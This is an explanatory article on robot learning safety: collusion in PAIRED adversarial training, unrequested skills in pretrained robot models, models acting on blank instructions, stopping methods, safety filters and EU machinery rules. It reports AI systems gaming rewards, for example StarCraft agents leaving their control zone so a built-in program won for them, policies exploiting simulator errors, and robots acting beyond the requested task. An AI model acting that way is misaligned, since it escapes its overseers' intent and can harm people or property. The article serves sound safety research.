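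Opponents also could not read Ace the way they read people. Hirano said she normally uses an opponent's emotions to judge what will come next, which she could not do with a robot. Most of the professionals were playing Ace for the first time, while its training data already included professional play. Ace won 75% of its matches against Shiomi, the only one listed for two dates, on the first date and all of them on the second. One player's results can't show whether practice helps, especially since Ace may have improved in between.

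"Superhuman" describes Ace's reaction time, but not its play as a whole. Its shots were about as fast as the professionals' but had much less spin than their best. Swift's 60% win rate is better described as "champion-level", the term in its paper's title. The soccer robots have only beaten scripted movements, so "superhuman" doesn't apply to them.

### An adversary that can help one side

Competition can also fail to teach a robot anything useful. In one common method, an adversary changes the robot's environment and is rewarded when the robot does badly, so it can earn that reward by making the task impossible.

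Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, saw this happen with a simulated one-legged hopper. The adversary applied extra torque to the hopper's joints at every step. At first, the adversary could use at most a tenth of the hopper's strength, but this limit rose to the hopper's full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

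Their alternative, called PAIRED, trains two robots in the same environment. The protagonist is the one the designers want to use, and the antagonist is there for comparison. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The adversary gets no reward for setting an impossible task, because both robots fail. It gets more reward by setting tasks that the antagonist can do but the protagonist can't yet. In the hopper experiment, PAIRED kept the task solvable, and the resulting policy performed better under changes in mass and friction than one trained against the ordinary adversary.

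But the antagonist also earns the regret as its reward, so it and the adversary are on the same side. With invented returns, the adversary's options might look like this:

| Torques chosen by the adversary | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Too strong for either robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult but fair | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Timed to suit the antagonist's hop | 13 | 3 | 10 |

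The last option yields the most reward. If the antagonist swings its leg forward just as the adversary pushes it forward, the push speeds the antagonist up. The same push can trip a protagonist that hops with a different rhythm. The adversary and antagonist would then be colluding, and the protagonist would learn to cope with one arbitrary rhythm instead of difficult conditions in general.

Dennis and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the adversary and antagonist coordinate perfectly, so the design includes some cooperation. In a maze, the adversary can help the antagonist only through the layout, but in the hopper experiment it can apply torques directly to the robot. In theory, the protagonist would eventually learn to do at least as well as the antagonist under any torques, but Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several learners together may never reach that equilibrium.

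The regret alone doesn't show whether the adversary is hindering the protagonist, helping the antagonist, or doing both, and neither do the hopper results. One check would be to run the trained antagonist with and without the extra torques. If it hops better with them, the adversary has been helping it.

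## Skills in pretrained robot models that nobody trained for

Most of the policies described so far learned one task from one reward. A pretrained robot model first learns from recordings of many activities, usually without a reward. Engineers then adapt it to a particular job. The model can still surprise them, partly because nobody knows everything in the recordings.

### What the models learn from and predict

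π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network with about 5 billion weights. Most of them come from an existing model that had learned from images and text, and another 860 million produce the movements. The model predicts the next 50 commands, the robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model predicts again.

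Training raises the average, over all the recordings, of

log *p*(next 50 commands | recent images and joint positions, prompt)

Training makes the recorded movements more probable. The recordings include people operating robots by remote control, earlier models' attempts, and videos from cameras that people wore. Some show failures, so the prompt also gives each recording's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. After training, engineers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model when the recordings had these labels, but could make it worse when they didn't.

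Another company, Generalist, first trained its model GEN-1 (April 2026) without robots, on more than half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost devices. GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each task.

Predicting recorded movements is a proxy too, and a model can do it well without being able to act. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an account by a student at the University of Toronto, describes a simulated humanoid that mostly jittered in place even though the model controlling it had low prediction error. The model had learned to continue whatever motion was already under way.

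Suppose a recording has 30 commands a second and a new movement begins every three seconds. A model that always continues the current movement is right 99% of the time, but a robot it controls never starts moving from rest. The team fixed the problem by hiding the joint positions in up to 60% of the training examples, which forced the model to use the camera images.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

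Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, has a memory of 30 seconds. An engineer can fill part of it with a recorded demonstration, leaving the rest for what the robot is currently sensing. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) gives results for ten short tasks, which included opening jars and taking money out of a wallet:

| Method | Data for each task | Average success |
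|---|---|---|
| One demonstration in memory, weights unchanged | 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| Ten gradient steps (small updates to the weights) | 5 minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 83% |

Generalist says it "did not explicitly train" the model to learn from a demonstration in memory. The training recordings were continuous, so they contained no sudden jumps from a demonstration to a different scene.

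This may be because physical work is repetitive, as Generalist suggests but did not test. Someone who packs boxes makes nearly the same movements for each one, so a model can better predict the movements for the next box by using its memory of the last one. It may then use a demonstration as if it were the previous repetition. The cube-turning hand's memory became useful in a similar way, although that policy was trained on a reward.

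Generalist gives no success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration. A robot facing a zipped pouch might unzip it anyway, so it's unclear how much of the 59% depends on the demonstration.

### A dustpan and a covered bowl

Some of GEN-1.5's behaviours departed from the demonstrations. In one case, the team fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. When the robot had a banana instead, it swept with that, and when it had a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl.

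In another case, the team trained the model for a single gradient step on recordings of someone putting a block into an open bowl, then covered the bowl with a piece of paper. The robot removed the paper, put the block in, and sometimes put the paper back.

Both behaviours count as unanticipated skills because they achieved the task's purpose on a real robot under changed conditions. Models fine-tuned only to place one block in one bowl sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour or category, a third behaviour that is harder to classify.

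Generalist shows these behaviours in videos but doesn't report how often they occurred. A robot that used the dustpan correctly in one of 20 attempts would be interesting but unreliable. Generalist says improvisation was stronger after fewer gradient steps, presumably because the model stayed closer to the wide range of behaviour it had learned at first.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

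Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on a pair of heavy industrial arms, the UR5e, for which it had no recordings of laundry folding. The recordings came mostly from a smaller, lighter robot. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had folded shirts with the smaller robot, also tried the task on the UR5e for the first time:

| | Average progress through the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
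| Expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

The comparison only covers first attempts, and the operators would probably have improved with practice. The result is still strong because the UR5e needs a different technique. On the smaller robot, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 made the UR5e grip the cloth from directly above.

Ai and colleagues say the model discovered this strategy. But their data included the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a bag in a backpack. The model may have learned how the arms should grip things from those recordings, and how to fold a shirt from the smaller robot.

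In a second test, described in *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence asked its robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. With only a general instruction, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken steps to train a second policy to give the instructions, after which the robot could do the task without a person.

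### Learning from videos of people

An earlier study, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a robot could learn from 14 hours of video of people doing household tasks. It used π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. Software tracked the people's hands in three dimensions, and training treated the hands as if they belonged to another kind of robot.

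For each of four tasks, the video contained something that the robot recordings lacked. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on robot recordings of the most similar task:

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
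| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of fully successful attempts, and the last two give scores based mainly on how many items the robot placed correctly. For eggs, 57% is close to chance, since the baseline put them in either carton at random.

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the overall improvement as about twofold. The first two tasks improved by about that much, but the average over all four rose from 42% to 66%, a factor of about 1.6.

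People had demonstrated the egg sorting, but the company was surprised that the model could learn from human video without any special method for matching hands to grippers. Kareer and colleagues found that this ability depended on the earlier robot training. They repeated the experiment with models trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the robot data, and with one also trained on data from other kinds of robot. Human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, but clear gains at 75% and above.

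Kareer and colleagues describe a "critical threshold", but each result comes from only 20 to 40 trials. With 20 trials per policy, the 25-point gain on the dresser task has a standard error of about 15 points. The data support a rise with more varied training, but they can't show whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

### Recoveries that the demonstrations left out

Two independent teams saw robot models unexpectedly recover from mistakes in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks. When the people recording demonstrations made a mistake, they returned the simulation to the start of that step, so the recordings showed almost no recoveries.

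The Toronto student's team trained a model on 22 of the tasks. After missing a grasp, the robot backed up, turned and tried again. It also changed its angle and tried again after hitting a door frame. The team discovered these behaviors only by watching test runs. The robot performed poorly on the tasks overall, with a final score of 1.78%.

The winning team, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), scored 26%. They report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that models trained on one task never recovered from mistakes, while the same network trained on all 50 tasks often did, for instance by picking up objects it had dropped.

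Recombination could explain this. An object on the floor is the result of a mistake in one task but a normal starting point in another, so a model trained on both may already have learned what to do. However, no task normally started with the gripper closed on empty air, which was a common failure. The robot usually got stuck when this happened, because the recordings almost never showed a gripper reopening afterward. The 50-task model learned to reopen it only in rare cases.

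Larchenko and colleagues wrote a rule by hand that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in training. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

### Whether a behaviour was already in the data

A company that claims a skill is new has to show that its training data did not contain that skill. People can't practically check this by watching the recordings, since half a million hours would take one person 171 years at eight hours a day.

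Generalist instead ran a language search over 1,891,392 scenes for those most similar to the dustpan task. The closest matches bore little resemblance to it, and Generalist says that, to the best of its knowledge, no recording showed a dustpan used this way. But a language search can miss actions that nobody described. If those scenes covered half a million hours, each would last about 16 minutes on average, and a recording labelled "cleaning the kitchen" could easily include someone scooping up a bottle cap.

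Physical Intelligence had the same difficulty with the air fryer. After much searching, the company found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some recordings from DROID, a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear elsewhere under a different label or in the background of another task.

Watching a random sample of scenes would not rule out examples of a skill either. Someone who watched 3,000 of Generalist's scenes and never saw a dustpan used as a scoop could be 95% confident that fewer than one scene in 1,000 showed this use. Almost 1,900 scenes could still show it.

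A direct test would be to remove every recording of a dustpan and retrain the model, but GEN-1.5's training had already taken more than eight months. Ai and colleagues ran a broader test on π0.7, training one version without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The version without the most varied data did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks. This shows that variety matters, but not which recordings a particular skill came from. It might be easier to give the robot a newly invented tool that no recording could contain.

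Both companies partly accept that their models recombine what they have learned. Ai and colleagues write that π0.7 may be "remixing" skills from other situations, and argue that generalisation consists of such remixing. Generalist compares its brief fine-tuning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", and reports that ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. This is weak evidence, because ten small steps can't move the weights far, whatever the model learns.

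It makes little difference to someone overseeing the robot whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of familiar skills. A model with 200 basic skills could combine them into 8 million different sequences of three, far too many to test. Knowing that the parts are familiar does help explain a behaviour afterwards.

### Helpful actions that nobody requested

A robot that sorts the other blocks after putting one in a bowl may undo an arrangement the person made deliberately, even if the sorting seems considerate. If the blocks were laboratory samples, sorting them by colour could ruin an experiment. Someone might also have put the paper over the bowl to keep things out.

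Generalist had raised this problem in April, when it released GEN-1. That model sometimes shook a bag to settle an object inside, tidied misplaced items or reached for things that were falling. Generalist wrote that such behaviours can be a strength but "at times a liability", because users also care about what a robot should not do. Catching a falling box is useful in an empty warehouse but could injure someone standing next to the robot. The Toronto student argues more broadly that harmful behaviours can emerge unpredictably, just as helpful ones can.

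The term "specification gaming" does not describe the block sorting well, because the model had no reward to increase by sorting. It had learned to predict what people do next, and people who have put one block away often put the others away too. That objective does not distinguish the actions a user requested from those that usually follow.

Some models act even without an instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six vision-language-action models in a simulated kitchen where the robot could do ten tasks, such as turning on the stove. When the instruction was blank, every model started moving the robot in all 200 trials. Five of the models completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of trials.

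The instruction did affect which task the robot chose. Two of the models completed the requested task at least 92% of the time, even in scenes prepared for a different task. But when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of trials.

Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Every demonstration shows a robot doing something, and some teams delete the moments when it stands still, so the models are never trained on an example of waiting. These results also show that a model can complete a task nobody has specified, which is why GEN-1.5 needs to be tested without a demonstration.

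### Teaching a model to stay still

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to stop the robot from moving when it had no task. They tested them with blank instructions, vague ones such as "do something", and nonsense:

| Method | How often the robot stayed still | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction | Never | Three of the six models completed more unrequested tasks |
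| Blocking movement when the instruction barely changes the model's plan | 96% to 100% with five models | π0.5 ignored 22% of real instructions and acted on 34% of nonsense ones |
| Fine-tuning on examples of holding still | 1% to 100%, depending on the training run and the instruction | The robot still acted when asked for an object that wasn't there |

In the second method, the model generates two plans, one with the real instruction and one with a blank instruction. The robot moves only if the distance between the plans exceeds a threshold, which Jang and colleagues set from the random variation in the model's plans. For one model, the threshold was 1.18, and the typical distance was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for a real instruction.

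Fine-tuning stopped the robot from completing tasks when the instructions were blank, vague or nonsensical. It completed none in 1,800 such trials, although its arm often drifted by more than 5 cm. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the fine-tuned models completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to check whether the robot could carry out the instruction it was given.

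Stopping a task already under way is a separate problem from not starting it. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary model begin a prohibited task in simulation, then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Some of the trained models never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but always turned it on when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped what the robot was holding.

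Their own method takes demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaces every recorded movement with a command to hold still and leave the gripper as it is. The model trains on these altered recordings together with normal recordings of permitted tasks. The table gives averages over three groups of tasks:

| Training method | Finished the prohibited task after taking over | Dropped an object or had another physical incident |
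|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Disrupting the model's internal response to the task | 50.6% | 14.4% |
| Moving away from the demonstrated actions | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Returning the arm to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Holding still | 1.3% | 0% |

In the two groups that Liu and colleagues studied most closely, the model's success rate on permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.9% and from 94.2% to 93.1% after they applied the method. When they left out the normal recordings, the model could no longer do any permitted task. They used the method only where holding still was safe, which would exclude, for example, a robot holding a pan over a flame.

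*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) alters a model's weights to remove recurring unwanted behaviour while preserving successful skills. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adjusts a model's internal signals, without changing its weights, to select among behaviours it has already learned.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) changes only the instructions, searching for wording that produces the desired behaviour. It uses a set of test cases to limit how often the new wording does harm, but that limit holds only when later situations resemble the test cases, and an improvised use of a dustpan might not resemble them.

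Retraining a model to avoid a behaviour also requires identifying the behaviour first. Liu and colleagues' method needs demonstrations of the prohibited task, and before the block-sorting videos, nobody at Generalist would have had a reason to record any. A more general approach might be to include recordings in the training data in which a person finishes the requested task and then waits, so that the model has examples of stopping.

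## Limiting what a policy may do without prescribing how it works

Engineers can also limit a robot's speed or force, or require it to keep a minimum distance from people. These limits apply to every behaviour, including ones nobody has foreseen. Within them, the robot can still do its job in any way that works.

### Constraints during training

A penalty in the reward puts a price on bad behaviour, and a policy will pay that price if it earns enough in return. A constraint instead states how much bad behaviour the designer will accept:

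maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *c*

Here *R*(π) is the policy's return, *C*(π) is a cost such as the share of time a motor exceeds its torque limit, and *c* is the highest acceptable cost.

The standard way to enforce a constraint uses a number called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The policy trains on *R* − λ*C*, as if λ were an ordinary penalty weight, but after each round the software changes the weight:

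new λ = max(0, λ + η(*C* − *c*))

where η sets the size of the change. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for each metre per second of speed, and at speed *v* its motors are over their limit for a share 0.05*v*² of the time. The designer accepts 5%. A fixed penalty weight of 100 gives exactly that, because 10*v* − 5*v*² is highest at 1 m/s. The designer then doubles the reward for speed:

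| | Penalty weight | Speed | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, fixed penalty | 100 | 1 m/s | 5% |
| Doubled reward, fixed penalty | 100 | 2 m/s | 20% |
| Doubled reward, multiplier | rises to 200 | 1 m/s | 5% |

A fixed penalty works as well as a multiplier if it has the right weight, but that weight changes whenever another part of the reward changes. Neither method guarantees safety at every moment, because *C* is an average.

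### A trot that nobody specified

In *LoComposition* (June 2026), Kordos, Franz and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, without any reward for how it moves its feet. They rewarded it only for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalized the mechanical power its joints used. They also limited torque, joint speed, body tilt and similar quantities, and gave the policy a height map of the ground.

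One method enforces the limits without a multiplier. When the robot breaks a limit, the software calculates a fraction δ that grows with the size of the violation. It then removes that fraction of the current reward and of all later rewards in the trial, as if the trial had ended with probability δ. If δ is 0.1 and the robot would otherwise earn 50 from that point on, the violation reduces its total by 5. Doubling every reward doubles this reduction, so the designer doesn't have to retune the penalty. But the method works only if future rewards are positive. If the penalty for using power outweighed the reward for walking, breaking a limit would reduce the robot's losses.

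The table compares versions of the training. Energy use is the energy spent divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance it travels. The last column gives the figure for the worst joint and limit.

| Training method | Terrain level reached | Energy use | Steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward with gait terms | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Constraints and energy charge (LoComposition) | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
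| LoComposition plus prescribed foot timing | 2.7 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| LoComposition with penalties instead of constraints | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| LoComposition without the energy charge | 3.7 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| LoComposition without limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

The robot learned to trot under limits on its behavior and a penalty for energy use. Prescribing how long its feet stayed in the air and how many touched the ground at once made it less efficient and worse on rough terrain. When the limits were removed, the policy exploited errors in the simulator.

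The fall from 13.3% to 0.5% is the 96% reduction that Kordos and colleagues report, but it reflects several changes at once. Compared with the version with penalties, which is a fairer baseline, constraints cut violations by about three-quarters. Even this may overstate the advantage, since the researchers tried only three penalty weights and only one produced a stable trot.

On a physical Go2, the LoComposition policy completed 14 of 15 obstacle runs and exceeded a limit about 1% of the time. The policy trained with the same limits but no penalty on energy use exceeded them less than 1% of the time in simulation, but in 14% and 16% of steps on two real obstacle courses. A policy that learns to stay within limits in training may not do so on a physical robot, and Kordos and colleagues say their method gives no formal guarantee of safety while the robot is running.

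### Restricting the available commands

A stricter approach is to give the policy no way to command the unwanted movement. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) did this in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* for a soft robotic fish that swims by bending its tail with a single motor.

The team's simulator for the robotic fish calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant. That speed is proportional to the size of the stroke times its frequency, so a 20° stroke once a second and a 2° flutter ten times a second produce the same simulated thrust. In real water, thrust also depends on swirls left by earlier strokes, but the simulator doesn't model them. A policy with direct control of the motor learned to flutter at frequencies for which the team had never checked the simulator against the real fish.

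Limiting the motor's speed would not have helped, because the policy could make the strokes smaller and faster. Maloney and colleagues instead had the policy set six numbers that describe a repeating wave: its frequency, its centre and four numbers for its shape. Software turns the wave into motor commands and caps its frequency at 4 Hz in training. To swim faster at the capped frequency, the fish has to make larger strokes. (The cap is not quite absolute, because the wave includes a component at twice the basic frequency.)

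The team measured how much of the tail's motion, weighted by the square of its speed, was below 4 Hz:

| Motion | Share below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Recordings used to fit the simulator | 92% |
| Simulated fish with the wave generator | 97% |
| Simulated fish with direct motor commands | 44% |
| Real fish with the wave generator | at least 62% |

Part of the shortfall on the real fish occurred because the team had mistakenly set the cap to 6 Hz instead of 4 Hz, which made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high.

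The fish still swam well in an outdoor pool without further training. It came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials, and in 5 of 8 trials where someone prodded it, stirred the water or gave it a bad start. But it could not turn tightly. It missed all four targets that were to the side and slightly behind it, and completed a clean figure of eight in only one of ten attempts. Maloney and colleagues attribute this to the wave generator, which limits how sharply the fish can turn.

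No unrestricted policy ever ran on the fish, so the pool tests show that the restricted policy works, but not that the restriction was necessary. Fluttering might have worked in real water too.

### Checking each command before the robot moves

A safety filter is separate software that checks a policy's commands and changes the unsafe ones. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter requires

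rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

so *h* may shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. The constant α determines how late the robot may slow down.

Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.2 m from a person. If *d* is the distance between them, *h* = *d* − 0.2 m, and α is 2 per second. When the arm is 0.5 m away, *h* is 0.3 m, so the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s:

| Distance from the person | Fastest permitted approach |
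|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 |

When the arm is half a metre from the person, the filter does not change a command of 0.4 m/s, but it replaces a command of 0.9 m/s with the nearest permitted one, 0.6 m/s. An arm that always moves at the limit is 0.24 m from the person a second later, and keeps approaching 0.2 m without reaching it.

These speeds assume that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move towards them at only 0.1 m/s, and if they approach at 1 m/s, the arm must retreat at 0.4 m/s. A filter that doesn't measure the person's speed will let the arm move too fast when someone approaches.

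### Backup controllers

The barrier rule also assumes that the robot can brake hard enough. To follow the limit from half a metre, the arm must slow by α²*h*, or 1.2 m/s every second. With α at 10 per second, it must slow by 30 m/s every second, about three times the acceleration of gravity.

Robots that can't brake this hard need a filter that intervenes earlier. One such filter uses a backup controller, designed only to keep the robot safe, and allows a command only if the backup could still prevent an accident afterwards. Suppose a wheeled robot is travelling at 2 m/s, 1.15 m from a wall, and can slow by 2 m/s every second, so it needs 1 m to stop. If it keeps its speed for another 0.1 seconds, it will have only 0.95 m left, so the backup has to brake now.

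*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) tested a backup of this kind on a simulated cart that balances a pole. In the original task, the learned policy was safe with or without the backup and earned more reward without it. When trials ran longer than those in training, the policy was almost never safe on its own but always safe with the backup.

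For legged robots, writing a formula for *h* is difficult. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a neural network learns to estimate whether an action is safe. The filter searches for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, and if it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. This extends filters to more complicated robots, but the network's estimates can be wrong.

### A filter on a pretrained robot model

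Engineers can also add a filter to a model they don't want to retrain. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added one to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. In simulation, an arm did tabletop tasks near an object it was supposed to leave alone. A vision-language model named this object at the start of each trial. Other software then used camera images to fit a keep-out zone around the object and move the zone with it. The filter kept the arm's gripper, wrist and forearm out of the zone.

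A collision here means any disturbance that moved the object by more than about 1 mm. The table averages six conditions, five of them with a moving object:

| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 29% | 50% |
| Task completed, collision | 34% | 11% |
| Task failed, no collision | 5% | 22% |
| Task failed, collision | 32% | 16% |

With the filter, the success rate (the sum of the first two rows) fell only slightly, from 63% to 61%, but the share of trials in which the arm avoided the object and failed the task rose from 5% to 22%. Agarwal points out that π0.5 plans ten commands at a time and doesn't observe the filter's corrections until its next plan, which can make it hard to find another route.

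On a small physical arm, the filter reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 trials to 3 of 16. Completed tasks fell from 13 to 11, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few trials.

### Where filters fail

Much of a filter's protection depends on its information about the surroundings. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the object moved 30 cm during the trial:

| Information the filter had | Trials with a collision |
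|---|---|
| No filter | 46% |
| The object's position at the start | 30% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22% |
| Exact shape and movement | 18% |

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found a similar pattern with learned filters. Filters given the true positions of objects kept the robot safe more reliably and let it complete more tasks than filters working from images.

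Even with exact information, collisions occurred in 18% of trials. The filter didn't cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximated how the rest of the arm would move. When no command could satisfy every limit, the software carried out the policy's original command. Agarwal suggests adding a safe fallback for such cases.

A filter also protects only what someone has listed. Agarwal's filter guards one object per trial, so a second glass on the table gets no protection. In six of 624 trials, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter guarded that one. A filter that keeps an arm away from people won't stop the arm from sorting laboratory samples that nobody asked it to touch.

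Adding more limits can make a task impossible, since a robot can't pick up a cup that is inside a keep-out zone. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a system that creates keep-out zones around places where a pretrained model has failed. A permanent zone for every small error would restrict the robot too much and lower its success rate, so after the first failure the system only pushes the arm back and lets the model try again. It also switches off the filter that enforces the zones while the robot is grasping or carrying something. This lets the robot handle objects, but leaves it unprotected when a mistake could make it drop or crush one.

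### Policies that rely on their protection

Engineers can switch on the filter during training so that the policy learns to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* does this and reports that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy and the filter together, with no safety term in the policy's reward.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives theoretical support for this separation. It proves that training with a safety filter can still produce the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary. But Agarwal's experiments show that a practical filter can fall far short of those conditions.

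A policy may also learn to rely on the filter for safety. Suppose an arm is rewarded for reaching a shelf quickly, and the filter always slows it near people. A policy that slows down by itself earns the same reward as one that keeps moving fast until the filter intervenes, so training doesn't favor either. If the filter's camera later fails, only the first policy still slows down. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained with a filter may perform badly without it, though this doesn't matter if the filter is always present and working.

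A fallback that is good at the task creates a stronger incentive for a policy to hand over control. Dharna and colleagues include Jakob Foerster's account of training agents to control small armies in the video game StarCraft II. Rewards rose as expected, but when the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in program, which was fairly good at fighting, then took over their units and won the reward for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over.

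The same problem could arise with a robot's backup controller, although the built-in program in StarCraft was not a safety system. If a backup steadies a walking robot whenever it stumbles, and the robot keeps earning reward, the policy may learn to stumble as an easy way to walk. Engineers can't simply remove the backup, as the StarCraft researchers removed the built-in program, but they could withhold reward while it is in control and record how often it takes over. Penalizing every takeover is riskier, because a large penalty could teach the robot to avoid difficult but useful movements.

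### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 but did not change this date. The same date appears in a later Northern Ireland Assembly document.

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers must design their control systems so that:

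- the machine doesn't act outside its defined task and movement space
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe
- safety software can record data about its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year

The first rule limits what a robot may do without prescribing how it works, but its strength depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. If a robot sorts blocks without being asked, it is acting outside the task of putting one block in a bowl, but arguably within the task of tidying a table. Manufacturers must also assess the risks from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, but only the risks that are foreseeable when they put the machine on the market.

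Which robots count as self-evolving is less clear. A robot whose weights change after sale presumably does. The certification company Intertek, which has a commercial interest in a broad reading, argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that the term may also cover a pretrained model that adapts while it operates. On that reading, it could include robots that adapt in context, as the hand that turned a Rubik's cube did.

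The rules are stricter when machine learning performs a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must then assess the self-evolving safety component. A learned safety filter could therefore need this assessment, while a learned policy behind a conventional filter might not.

More detailed rules on AI will come later. The Digital Omnibus, also on EUR-Lex, removed machinery from the part of the EU's AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves protections for workers in limbo for two years. That is true of the AI Act's requirements, but the Machinery Regulation's own health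 and safety requirements apply in the meantime, as EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Technical standards could give manufacturers more specific guidance, but those for walking robots are late. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a trade magazine's guide that covers five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots. None of the five had been published when the guide was written, a few months before the regulation takes effect.

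## Judging a policy by its results when its method was not predicted

Limits on speed, force or distance rule out some kinds of harm, but engineers still have to decide whether a policy that stays within those limits is good enough to use. If nobody can predict how it will do its task, they can judge it by its results.

### Surer of the outcome than of the move

The argument for judging by results comes from chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making the same moves. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves. They could still predict that it would play to win and would usually succeed.

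*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, presents the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that as a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a human opponent writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The opponent then has the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects very different results from the game. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because the program has probably found a good move,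 whereas the same move from RandomBlue should make the opponent expect to win sooner.

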